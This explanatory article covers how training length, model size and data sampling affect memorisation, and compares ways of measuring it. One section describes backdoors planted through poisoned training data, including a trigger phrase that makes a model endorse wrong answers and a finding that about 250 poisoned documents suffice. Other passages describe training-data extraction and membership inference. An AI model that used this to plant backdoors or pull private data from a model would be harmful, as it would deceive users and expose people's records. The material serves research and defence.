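# How training length, model size and data sampling affect memorisation in neural networks

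## How training works and what it means to memorise

A neural network memorises when it stores particular training examples, as distinct from the patterns that many examples share. The simplest form is verbatim memorisation, in which a model can reproduce a stretch of its training data exactly. For example, a language model that has memorised a web page can continue it word for word from its opening lines. Researchers care about memorisation because it can expose private records and copyrighted text, and because a model can score well on a test by storing the answers. How much a model memorises depends heavily on how long developers train it, how large they make it, and how often they show it each part of the data.

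### One step of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open language models, describes one network with 7 billion parameters and another with 32 billion. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) gives the example of "This is preposterous!", which might be split into six tokens, including three for "preposterous".

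At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "Mary had a little", a good model gives "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one. The loss on a token measures how bad the prediction was, and is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens. A token given probability 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, one given 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. If the loss on every token of a page is close to zero, repeatedly picking the most likely next token will reproduce the page.

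Training lowers the loss in small steps. Each step takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the loss fastest), and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, write the update in essentially this form:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta L(x_j,\theta_{\text{old}})$$

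Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $m$ for the number of examples in the batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The smaller *Olmo 3* model trained on batches of about 4 million tokens, so it needed somewhat under 1.5 million steps to process 5.93 trillion tokens. An epoch is one full pass over the training data.

Developers also keep some data out of training. The loss on this held-out data indicates whether the model has learned anything that carries over to new text. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) held out two random samples, each 0.1% of their 825 GiB corpus, and warned that some documents might still have copies in both the training data and the held-out data.

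What does a step on one text do to the loss on another? Suppose the batch contains a single text $z$, and consider some text $x$. For a small step,

$$\Delta L(x) \approx -\eta\;\nabla L(x)\cdot\nabla L(z).$$

If $x$ and $z$ are the same text, the right-hand side is minus $\eta$ times a square, so the loss on that text goes down. If they differ, the sign depends on the angle between the two gradients. Two reports of the same football match probably pull the parameters in similar directions, so a step on one also lowers the loss on the other. When the gradients oppose each other, a step on $z$ raises the loss on $x$. This is enough to explain forgetting, since later steps move parameters that the earlier text depended on.

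In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained versions of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and resumed training on the usual data, adding passages about invented subjects (a government of Mars, for instance) that the model could not have seen before. Each passage took up part of one sequence in a batch of 2,048 sequences. Even so, the log probability of key phrases from the passage rose sharply almost at once, then fell as training continued on other text. When the team showed a passage ten times, 100 steps apart, the gains accumulated because each repeat came before the previous gain had worn off.

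Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, do the same calculation for the more complex optimiser used in practice to train language models. An update's effect on a text depends on how sensitive the text's loss is to changes in the parameters, how large the update is, and how closely its direction matches the direction that would lower the loss. They measure this match as a cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

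They applied this to Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters and public checkpoints. Texts that the finished model could recite aligned unusually closely with their own updates. The cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited texts with more than five copies in the corpus, about 0.25 for rarer recited texts, and 0.18 for texts the model did not recite. For most of training, updates from the rest of the data worked against the much-copied recited texts, while their average effect on the rare ones was close to zero. This would explain why some texts need many repetitions and others hardly any, since the model must keep relearning the first kind. However, the sample is small (32 texts per group), and the team simulated the updates at saved checkpoints instead of replaying the real ones. It also remains unclear from these measurements why the rest of the data interferes so little with a given rare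 text.

### Memorising and generalising

A random serial number is the clearest case of something a model can only memorise, because no other text helps to predict its digits. Carlini and colleagues tested a similar case. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small corpus of financial news, trained a model on it, and compared the probabilities the model gave to all possible versions of the number. The inserted number ranked first, about fifteen times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

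By contrast, a model that has trained on enough sums can learn the rule for addition and apply it to pairs of numbers that were not in its training data. Good performance on data outside the training set is called generalisation. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that output alone may not show whether a model has memorised or generalised. If the training data contains the question "What is 2<sup>100</sup>?" and its 31-digit answer, a model that later prints all 31 digits may have stored them or calculated them.

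*TRAP* (2026) avoids the ambiguity. In one of its experiments, most of the training examples are questions about applicants' dossiers that follow a learnable pattern. A small share ask for the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appears nowhere in the dossier, so the model has to memorise it to answer correctly.

Most real text falls between a serial number, which a model can only memorise, and a sum, which it can work out from a rule. A single training step can lead a model both to memorise and to generalise. Chang and colleagues tested each invented passage with a sentence in its exact wording, a paraphrase, and a statement that combined facts from several sentences. Seeing the passage helped the model most with the exact wording and least with the combined statement. But when the team reworded the passage each time they showed it, the gap between exact wording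 and paraphrase almost disappeared. How much of a text's wording a model stores, relative to its content, thus depends partly on whether the training data repeats that wording or varies it.

A network can memorise training data before it is overtrained, the stage at which loss on the training data keeps falling while loss on held-out data has begun to rise. Carlini and colleagues trained a network of about 600,000 parameters on 5 MB of news plus one sentence containing a social security number, and stopped before overtraining, when held-out loss was lowest. Given the first two to four digits, the model completed the rest. Held-out loss doesn't reveal this kind of memorisation because it is an average over ordinary text, and storing a few digits makes no visible difference to it.

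### Sampling, training length and model size

In training, sampling means how often the model is trained on each part of the data. (The word also refers to how a finished model picks its next token when it writes, which affects the output but doesn't change the parameters.) Developers usually upweight some of the data, which means using it more often than the rest. Gao and colleagues, for example, included Wikipedia three times in each full pass over their corpus.

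*Olmo 3* first removed duplicates from its web data, which cut it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. It then deliberately repeated some of the remaining text, so that the text a quality classifier rated highest appeared up to seven times. One epoch over the resulting mixture therefore covers some pages several times and others not at all.

The useful quantity for a single page is times seen, which is the number of copies in the corpus multiplied by the sampling weight and the number of epochs. Suppose a source contains 2 copies of a page. At the natural sampling rate, every document appears once per epoch. If training samples the source at 3 times that rate for 2 epochs, the page appears 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 times. If the sampler draws documents at random, 12 is an average and the true count will vary a little.

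Another way to upweight a page is to multiply its loss. Tripling the loss has much the same effect on a plain gradient step as putting three copies of the page in one batch. Spreading three copies across a run is different, because the model trains on other text between them.

A training run can get longer by repeating the same data or by using new data. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, write $D = RU$, where $D$ is the total number of tokens the model processes, $R$ the number of epochs and $U$ the number of unique tokens. For a given model, doubling $R$ takes the same computation as doubling $U$. They found that, measured by held-out loss, a token in a second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one, and that tokens in later epochs were worth less.

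The two ways of lengthening training affect the example page very differently. The page has 2 copies in the data and a threefold sampling weight, so it appears 6 times per epoch. Suppose an epoch is 100 billion tokens long, and any new data contains no more copies of the page and doesn't change those 6 appearances.

| Run | Tokens processed | Times seen | Average gap between showings |
|---|---|---|---|
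| One epoch | 100 billion | 6 | 17 billion tokens |
| Two epochs over the same data | 200 billion | 12 | 17 billion tokens |
| One epoch, with 100 billion new tokens added | 200 billion | 6 | 33 billion tokens |

Doubling the length of training by repeating the data doubles the number of times each text appears and keeps the spacing between appearances the same. If the extra training uses new data instead, each text appears as often as before, but training on other text has twice as long to undo the effect of each appearance. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested the effect of corpus size at a realistic scale by inserting chosen texts up to 256 times into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus memorised the texts less well, an effect known as dilution. The team also trained six models with the texts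 inserted only during particular phases of training, and found that a model can forget a text that does not appear again. Memorisation therefore depends on the size of the corpus and when the copies appear, as well as how many there are.

Model size is the number of parameters, and developers seldom change it alone. A common recipe uses about 20 training tokens for each parameter, so a larger model also trains for longer, on more new data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters this way, and the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Anyone comparing models of different sizes therefore has to specify what else changed.

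### Backdoors, and three views of memorisation

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. An attacker plants it by inserting or altering training examples so that the trigger and the unwanted behaviour occur together. These are called poisoned examples.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a simple case. A model has learned to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. After poisoning, it still does so unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with the user's wrong answer, such as that the capital of Peru is Quito. For a working backdoor of this kind, the attack success rate (the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the backdoor behaviour) is close to 100%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stays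 at about 88%, so ordinary testing would miss the problem.

Backdoors are relevant to memorisation because a model learns both from a very small part of its data. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to make their models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the model with 13 billion parameters, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. But a backdoor works on prompts that were never in the training data, so the model has learned a small rule rather than stored a text. Whether the same factors govern backdoors and memorisation is an open question.

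There are three main views of why networks memorise. The first is that high accuracy requires it, because real data contains many rare cases that a model can get right only by storing them. The second attributes verbatim memorisation to repetition. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) lean towards this view in their review of the evidence, *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. They hold that when a model appears to have memorised a text it saw only once, it could often have rebuilt that text from a template or a frequent pattern. The third view is that memorisation is limited by capacity, the greatest amount of information about its training data that a model can store, so storing more of one text leaves less capacity for others. Morris and colleagues estimate this capacity at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. All three views could be partly right, but they lead to different predictions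 about how a longer run, a larger network or a heavier sampling weight will affect memorisation.

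## How memorisation is measured

Researchers measure memorisation in several ways, which can give opposite results for the same text. For example, a software licence with thousands of copies in the training data is among the easiest texts to extract from a language model, but it scores close to zero on a measure that compares models trained with and without one particular document.

### Greedy extraction

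The most common test gives a model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it produces what comes next. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) set out the version that many later studies follow. They prompted models with a stretch of training text and had each model generate 50 tokens by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. A passage counted as extractable only if all 50 tokens, about 25 words on average in their corpus, matched the original. The prompt, or prefix, is usually 50 tokens long as well.

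Greedy decoding gives the same output every time, so each passage needs only one attempt and the result is a yes or no. Even so, researchers test only a sample of a corpus this way. Carlini and colleagues estimated that running a 6-billion-parameter model on the whole Pile would take more than 30 years on a single graphics processor, so they tested samples of about 50,000 sequences.

How much memorisation a test finds depends heavily on the prompt. In a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text, the same model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prefix and 65% after a 450-token prefix. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes an extreme case in which GPT-2 produced the first 25 digits of pi when given "3.14159" and the first 799 when given "pi is 3.14159". The model had stored the digits in both cases, so a failed extraction is weak evidence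 that a model has not memorised something.

### Memorised or merely predictable?

A match can also be misleading, because a model can complete some texts it has never seen. To measure how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave their prompts to GPT-2, which had been trained on a different corpus. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A model of similar size that had been trained on the passages completed 40%.

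Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turned this check into a formal test. They compared the model's success on training passages with its success on similar passages that it could not have seen, and claimed memorisation only where the model did clearly better on the training passages. For OLMo 2 32B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, they used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from articles dated after the data ended.

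When a match required only 10 tokens, the model completed 7.5% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate was about 1.8%, so ordinary prediction could account for roughly 24% of the apparent extractions. When a match required 50 tokens, the model completed 0.74% of the training passages and just one of the 5,000 new ones, which turned out to overlap with the training data. Requiring 50 tokens therefore removes nearly all lucky guesses, but the test then misses anything shorter, such as a phone number.

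Another way to test for memorisation is to delete the text and train again. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters and collected the passages for which each model, given the first 25 tokens, produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

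The team searched the original data for a random sample of these passages and found close variants of every one, which the search for exact copies had missed. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target passage, the model reproduced only about 1% of the passages, mostly easy patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

In another experiment, models were fine-tuned on copies of a recent text with about half of the tokens replaced by random ones. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then reproduce the original text, although no training example contained it intact.

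Some researchers conclude from results like these that extraction is poor evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues reply that a model trained on a near-copy has, in effect, seen the text. This seems right for most of the 40%, which mainly shows that deleting only exact copies removes little. The remaining 1% is the kind of predictable text that a comparison with unseen passages would identify.

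However, the experiment complicates the counting of copies, because if a model also learns the wording from near-copies, the number of exact copies understates how often it has seen a text. The undercount is probably largest for boilerplate, which circulates in many slightly different versions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the deletion experiment with a model of about a billion parameters, reports that many of the passages the model could complete were licences and similar boilerplate.

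### Probabilistic extraction

Most users never see greedy output, because deployed systems usually sample. They pick each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities or some adjusted version of them, so the same prompt can give a different answer each time. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore measure the chance that a passage appears at least once in $n$ samples. If $q$ is the chance that it appears in one sample, then

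$$P(\text{at least one match in } n \text{ samples}) = 1-(1-q)^n .$$

Researchers compute $q$ by multiplying together the model's probability for each token in the passage, given the tokens before it. Running the passage through the model once gives all of these probabilities, so they don't have to draw any samples.

Small differences in per-token probability compound over a passage. If each of 50 tokens has probability 0.98, then $q = 0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$, and the passage appears in about 36% of samples. If each has probability 0.90, then $q \approx 0.005$, and it takes about 580 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once. Greedy decoding does not show this difference. It reproduces both passages exactly, because a token with probability 0.90 or higher is always the most likely one.

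Greedy decoding can also miss a passage that sampling often produces. Suppose 49 of a passage's 50 tokens each have probability 0.999 and the other has probability 0.40, while a wrong token in its place has probability 0.50. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token, even though sampling produces the full passage 38% of the time.

| Token probabilities | Chance per sample | Samples needed for a 95% chance | Greedy match |
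|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens at 0.98 | 36% | 7 | Yes |
| 50 tokens at 0.90 | 0.5% | about 580 | Yes |
| 49 tokens at 0.999, one at 0.40 behind a rival at 0.50 | 38% | 7 | No |

Hayes and colleagues found a real passage of this last kind. In Pythia 12B, the correct token ranked first at every position except one, where it ranked second. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and did not return to the correct text, whereas sampling reproduced the whole passage 16% of the time.

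Greedy extraction from Pythia 2.8B succeeded on 1.3% of 10,000 emails from the Enron corpus, and the rate rose to about 9% with enough samples. But the greedy rate overstates what someone could extract with few attempts. Extracting 1.3% of the emails with 99.9% probability for each one would take about 170 samples per email.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but for the same required chance of success, its probabilistic rate was lower at every number of samples.

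With enough samples, a model might produce almost any text by luck. Hayes and colleagues tested this with emails from a different collection, which the model had not trained on. Allowing 500,000 samples and requiring a 90% chance of success, they could generate 0.3% of the unseen emails, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

A passage can also be far more probable than unseen text and still be practically impossible to extract. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) distinguishes extraction, which means recovering training text from a model's outputs, from memorisation, which covers recovering it by any examination of the model.

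Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between memorisation and extraction for *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, using a newer book by the same author to establish how high the probability of unseen text can be. By that standard, the model has memorised passages covering 68.5% of the novel. But with 100,000 samples per passage, someone could reliably extract only 12.3% of it. The weakest passages that count as memorised have probabilities near $10^{-21}$, and at a thousand samples a second, producing one of them would take about seven times the age of the universe. Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things, so anyone quoting one should specify the measure.

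### Near-verbatim matching

Exact matching misses a copy that differs from the original by a single comma. Near-verbatim measures allow small differences, either by permitting a fixed number of edits or by requiring a minimum similarity score. A survey by Ishihara (2023), *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models*, describes one version that uses BLEU, a score developed for machine translation that measures the overlap between two texts. This version counts a text as memorised if its BLEU score is above 0.75, a threshold the measure's inventors picked by looking at examples.

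Exact matching misses a good deal of near-verbatim copying. Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token passage as extracted even if the output differs from it by up to five token edits. With 100,000 samples, this raises the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* from 12.3% to 18.7%.

No tolerance for near-matches is obviously correct. A looser tolerance counts more text that the model could have predicted without memorising it, so the comparison with unseen text has to use the same tolerance. The exact probability of a near-match is also hard to calculate, because even a few edits can produce an enormous number of variants. Measures based on matching words also miss close paraphrases.

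### Ordinary prompts

Extraction tests usually prompt a model with text from its training data, which ordinary users seldom type. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared such prompts with more natural ones. They used three open models whose training data is public: Comma (7 billion parameters), a version of Comma with further training on Danish text, and Olmo 3 32B. They generated 200,000 outputs and searched the models' training data for matches to each.

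When the prompts were everyday sentences, 0.4% to 0.9% of the outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data. The share was 1.4% to 2.8% for sentences that resembled the training data without appearing in it, and 9.0% to 13.6% for 50-token prefixes of real training documents.

Without a prompt, however, the models copied about as much as they did with training prefixes, or more, in three of the four combinations of model and corpus. For Olmo 3, 41% of the unprompted outputs contained a long copied stretch. Most of this was boilerplate such as licences, code and templates, but boilerplate does not fully explain the copying. Even counting only stretches that occur once in the corpus, Comma copied slightly more without a prompt (6.6% of outputs) than with a training prefix (5.1%).

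The study also shows that the standard test can miss much of what a model copies. Given a training prefix, the models produced the true 50-token continuation only 1.0% to 2.2% of the time. Most of the long stretches they copied came from other documents, so a test against the original continuation doesn't count them.

All three are base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, so the rates may not carry over to commercial products. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that the aligned GPT-4o recalled on average about 7% of the words in a copyrighted book, and that fine-tuning raised recall well above this, to as much as 85–90% for some books. The rate measured on a released model is therefore a lower bound on what it has memorised.

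### Loss and membership inference

Extraction gives no signal until a model has learned a passage almost perfectly. Loss is more sensitive. A passage of $k$ tokens with average loss $L$ has probability

$$q = e^{-kL},$$

so loss and probabilistic extraction contain the same information on different scales. Suppose training lowers the average loss on a 50-token passage from 3 to 2. Its probability rises from about $10^{-65}$ to about $10^{-43}$, and every practical extraction test still returns zero, but the loss has plainly changed. This is consistent with what Wei and colleagues found in *Hubble*, where loss revealed memorisation after fewer copies than extraction needed.

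Loss is an imperfect measure of memorisation because it also reflects how predictable a text is. Carlini and colleagues point out in *The Secret Sharer* that a good model of English should give "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. A low loss is therefore evidence of memorisation only if it is low compared with the model's loss on similar unseen text, or with another model's loss on the same text.

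Membership inference uses such signals to judge whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest method classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. Ishihara describes how attackers combine membership inference with extraction. They generate many texts with the model, then keep those with unusually low perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) as probable training data.

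Researchers disagree about how reliable membership inference is for large language models. Liu and colleagues review two of the reasons. First, in many tests, the texts from inside and outside the training data also differ in some other way. If the outside texts are all more recent, for example, a method can score well by recognising dates. Second, near-copies make membership unclear, because a page may be absent from the corpus while most of its sentences are present.

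Membership is also a weaker property than memorisation in the everyday sense. If a test correctly identifies a text as part of the training data, the text left some trace in the model, but that trace may be too faint for anyone to recover the words.

### The exposure score

Exposure avoids the problem of predictable text by using secrets that nobody could predict. Carlini and colleagues introduced it in *The Secret Sharer*, the source of the random-number experiment. Researchers call a planted sentence of this kind a canary. After training, they rank all the secrets that could have filled the same place by the probability the model gives them. If there are $N$ possible secrets,

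$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2(\text{rank}).$$

The random number ranked first among a billion candidates, so its exposure was $\log_2 10^9 \approx 30$, the maximum. Each halving of the rank adds one to the exposure. A secret the model has learned nothing about typically ranks near the middle, which gives an exposure of about 1.

The exposure score is useful for testing a training procedure before using it on private data. Carlini and colleagues applied it to Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, which trained on the messages of millions of users. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10. That score places the canary in the top thousandth of the candidates, well short of what their extraction method needed.

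Exposure depends only on rank, so it does not measure the probability that a model will output the secret. In the random-number example, the model's most likely first digit was 0 instead of the correct 2, so greedy decoding from "The random number is" would have produced the wrong first digit even though the secret had the maximum exposure. Scores from different sets of candidates are not comparable, because the maximum depends on the number of candidates.

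Another difficulty is that the score depends on much besides how often the secret appears in training. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, planted four-digit codes, which have a maximum exposure of 13.3, in fine-tuning data. In GPT-OSS-20B, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every planted code appeared four times. The median rose to the maximum when the data also contained other codes that appeared more often. In a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, moving a code's eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised the median from 3.3 to 6.8.

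Whether the prompt contained the code had the largest effect. The model always had to write the code in its answer. When the training prompt also contained the code, GPT-OSS-20B learned to copy it and had little to gain by storing it, so its median exposure with the code hidden was still below 1.2 after 64 showings. When the team removed the code from the training prompt, the median reached the maximum within 16 showings. A low score on one set of canaries therefore gives limited reassurance about real records, which may appear in the data in a different form.

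### Counterfactual memorisation

The most direct way to find out what a model owes to one example is to train it with and without that example. Counterfactual memorisation is the difference in performance:

$$\text{mem}(x) = P(\text{correct on } x \mid \text{trained with } x) - P(\text{correct on } x \mid \text{trained without } x).$$

Each term is an average over many training runs on random subsets of the data. For an image classifier, "correct" means giving the right label. For language models, *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) used the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly. If models trained on a page get 90% of its tokens right and models not trained on it get 40%, the page scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

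Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models (about 112 million parameters each) on each of three datasets. Each model was trained on a random quarter of its dataset's roughly two million documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from the other 300. This design gives a memorisation score for every document without training new models for each one.

Rare and unusual texts had the highest scores. A news announcement entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, whereas formulaic reports on stock options, which had many near-copies in the data, scored about 0.04. Removing one such report changes little, because the model learns the wording from the others. The hardest texts, such as badly formatted pages, also scored low, since even the models that trained on them predicted them poorly.

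The formula already accounts for predictability, because a model that never saw a predictable text will also do well on it. But it does not detect anything stored from several copies. If the same password appears in twenty emails, each email may score close to zero even though the model can reproduce the password.

The measure is also impractical for large models. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues rejected it because it requires training hundreds or thousands of them. Zhang and colleagues used small models and trained them for 60 epochs, although accuracy on held-out text began to fall after about five. Their ranking of documents is informative, but the sizes of the scores probably don't apply to large models that see most text only once or a few times.

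### Which measure suits which question

The right measure depends on what the researcher wants to know and on how much access they have.

| Question | Suitable measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How often will users see copied text? | Near-verbatim matching on realistic prompts | Many outputs and a searchable training corpus |
| Could someone recover this passage by trying? | Probabilistic extraction with a long prefix | Token probabilities and the original text |
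| Does this way of training reveal rare secrets? | Exposure | Planting canaries before training |
| Has the model learned anything from this text? | Loss, compared with similar unseen text | Token probabilities and a good comparison set |
| Does performance on this example depend on having trained on it? | Counterfactual memorisation | Many training runs |

Greedy extraction takes little compute and approximates an answer to the second question. It is adequate for showing that a large effect exists, but risky for comparing models whose rates are close. None of these measures gives the total amount a network can store, so researchers studying capacity measure memorisation in bits.

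The choice of measure also affects the dispute between the three views. Those who think accuracy requires memorisation rely mainly on counterfactual scores, which are highest for rare examples, while those who attribute memorisation to repetition rely mainly on extraction, which finds repeated text most easily. Evidence that removing duplicates reduces extraction can't settle whether a model needs to memorise rare examples, because the two measures largely identify different texts.

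## The view that high accuracy requires memorising rare examples

Image classifiers often label 95–100% of their training images correctly but only 50–80% of new ones. To fit the training set this closely, they must memorise the labels of unusual or mislabelled images, such as a cat labelled "dog", which they couldn't predict from the rest of the data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that on the kind of data people collect in practice, a model that doesn't memorise such labels will be less accurate on new examples. This differs from the textbook view that such memorisation is a fault to be prevented by limiting the model's complexity.

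### The argument from rare subgroups

Real categories are mixtures of subgroups. "Bird", for example, covers many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. A training set drawn from such a mixture contains many subgroups with just one example and misses others.

Suppose a training set of $n$ images includes one photograph of a bird species that looks like no other bird in the data. If that species makes up about 1 in $n$ of all future images, learning the label raises accuracy by about $1/n$, because the model will then recognise other photographs of the species. If the photograph is an outlier unlike any future image, learning its label doesn't improve accuracy. One example is not enough to distinguish these cases. But memorising a useless label does little harm, since similar images are unlikely to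 appear again, whereas missing a useful one lowers accuracy on a whole subgroup. Memorising both therefore gives the highest expected accuracy.

The learner should still fit a subgroup's only example when its label may be wrong, as long as that label is more likely to be right than any alternative, although the expected gain is smaller. However, memorising a wrong label can do harm when the subgroup has many examples. If nine robins are labelled "bird" and a tenth is labelled "aeroplane", the other nine show what the tenth label should have been.

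Feldman's main theorem puts a price on each once-seen example that a learner fails to fit. In its simplest form,

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of once-seen examples misclassified}.$$

The price $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subgroup, given that it appeared exactly once in the sample. If $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup, then

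$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}.$$

The bound holds for every learning algorithm and is relative to the best algorithm that has the same data but no access to the true subgroup frequencies. This restriction matters because an algorithm given those frequencies could skip the negligible subgroups with almost no loss of accuracy.

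In the Zipf distribution, a standard long-tailed distribution, the $i$-th most common subgroup has frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. If there are ten equally common classes, a learner that doesn't fit these examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. The lowest achievable error in this setting is about 15%.

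A learner that doesn't memorise can also lose almost no accuracy. This happens when the tail contains only subgroups far rarer than 1 in $n$, even if the sample is full of examples seen only once. Memorisation improves accuracy when subgroups with a frequency of around 1 in $n$ make up a good share of the data, but the theorem doesn't show that it always does.

### A worked example

Suppose 5,000 rare subgroups each make up 1 in 20,000 of a population, a quarter of it in total, and the rest is easy to learn. A developer draws 10,000 examples. The expected number of rare subgroups that appear exactly once is

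$$5{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{20{,}000} \times \left(1-\frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{9{,}999} \approx 1{,}516.$$

Together these subgroups make up 1,516 / 20,000, or 7.6%, of future cases. If the model gets a subgroup's cases right only when it has fitted the one example from that subgroup, not fitting these examples lowers accuracy by 7.6 points. The loss would be 6.8 points if the model instead guessed among ten equally likely labels, because a tenth of its guesses would be right.

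If another 5% of the population consists of one-off oddities, the sample will contain about 500 of them. The sample then has about 2,016 examples that each look like the only one of their kind. If the learner does not fit a random quarter of these, it loses a quarter of the 7.6 points. To lose nothing, it must fit all 2,016, including the 500 that will never be useful.

Drawing more examples does not reduce the cost straight away:

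| Examples drawn | Rare subgroups never seen | Seen once | Seen twice or more | Most that not fitting the once-seen can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,033 | 1,516 | 451 | 7.6 points |
| 20,000 | 1,839 | 1,839 | 1,321 | 9.2 points |
| 40,000 | 677 | 1,353 | 2,970 | 6.8 points |
| 100,000 | 34 | 168 | 4,798 | 0.8 points |

The accuracy lost by not memorising rises at first because many subgroups go from unseen to seen once, and falls later as they gain a second and third example. In this example the rare subgroups eventually run out, but in a real long tail there may always be rarer ones that have yet to appear.

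This argument assumes that fitting one example makes the model more accurate across that example's whole subgroup, which Feldman calls coupling. When coupling is weak, the accuracy lost by not fitting the example shrinks in proportion. Coupling clearly holds for methods that copy the label of the nearest training example, and there is a proof for certain linear classifiers in high dimensions. For deep networks it is only a plausible guess, so the argument needs experimental support.

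### Tests on image datasets

The main experiments come from Feldman and Zhang's *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They estimated the counterfactual memorisation of image labels by training 2,000 models on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They trained each model on a random 70% of the dataset.

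On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number of randomly chosen images. Removing the highly memorised images lowered accuracy more even though they included mislabelled and unrecognisable ones, which a model should be better off without.

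Still, the gap is only 0.8 points. Removing the images also removes anything they could have taught the model about patterns shared with other images, so the experiment shows that the memorised examples are useful, but not that they are useful because the model memorises them.

A sharper test is whether many memorised training images each help with a few similar test images and little else, as they should if the theory is right. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs in which a training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

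| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, which were at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52% overall and from 72% to 45% on the test images in the pairs, which accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. Such a concentrated loss is hard to explain by missing general patterns, which would have hurt many other images too.

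Near-duplicate images inflate the result but do not account for all of it. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 percentage points, the two were almost always near-copies or came from the same set of photographs. CIFAR-100 has especially many such pairs. Memorisation helps with them because the test set overlaps with the training set, so the gain is little evidence of how well a model performs on new images. However, more than 80% of the effects were below 40 points, and most of those pairs were different photographs of similar-looking things.

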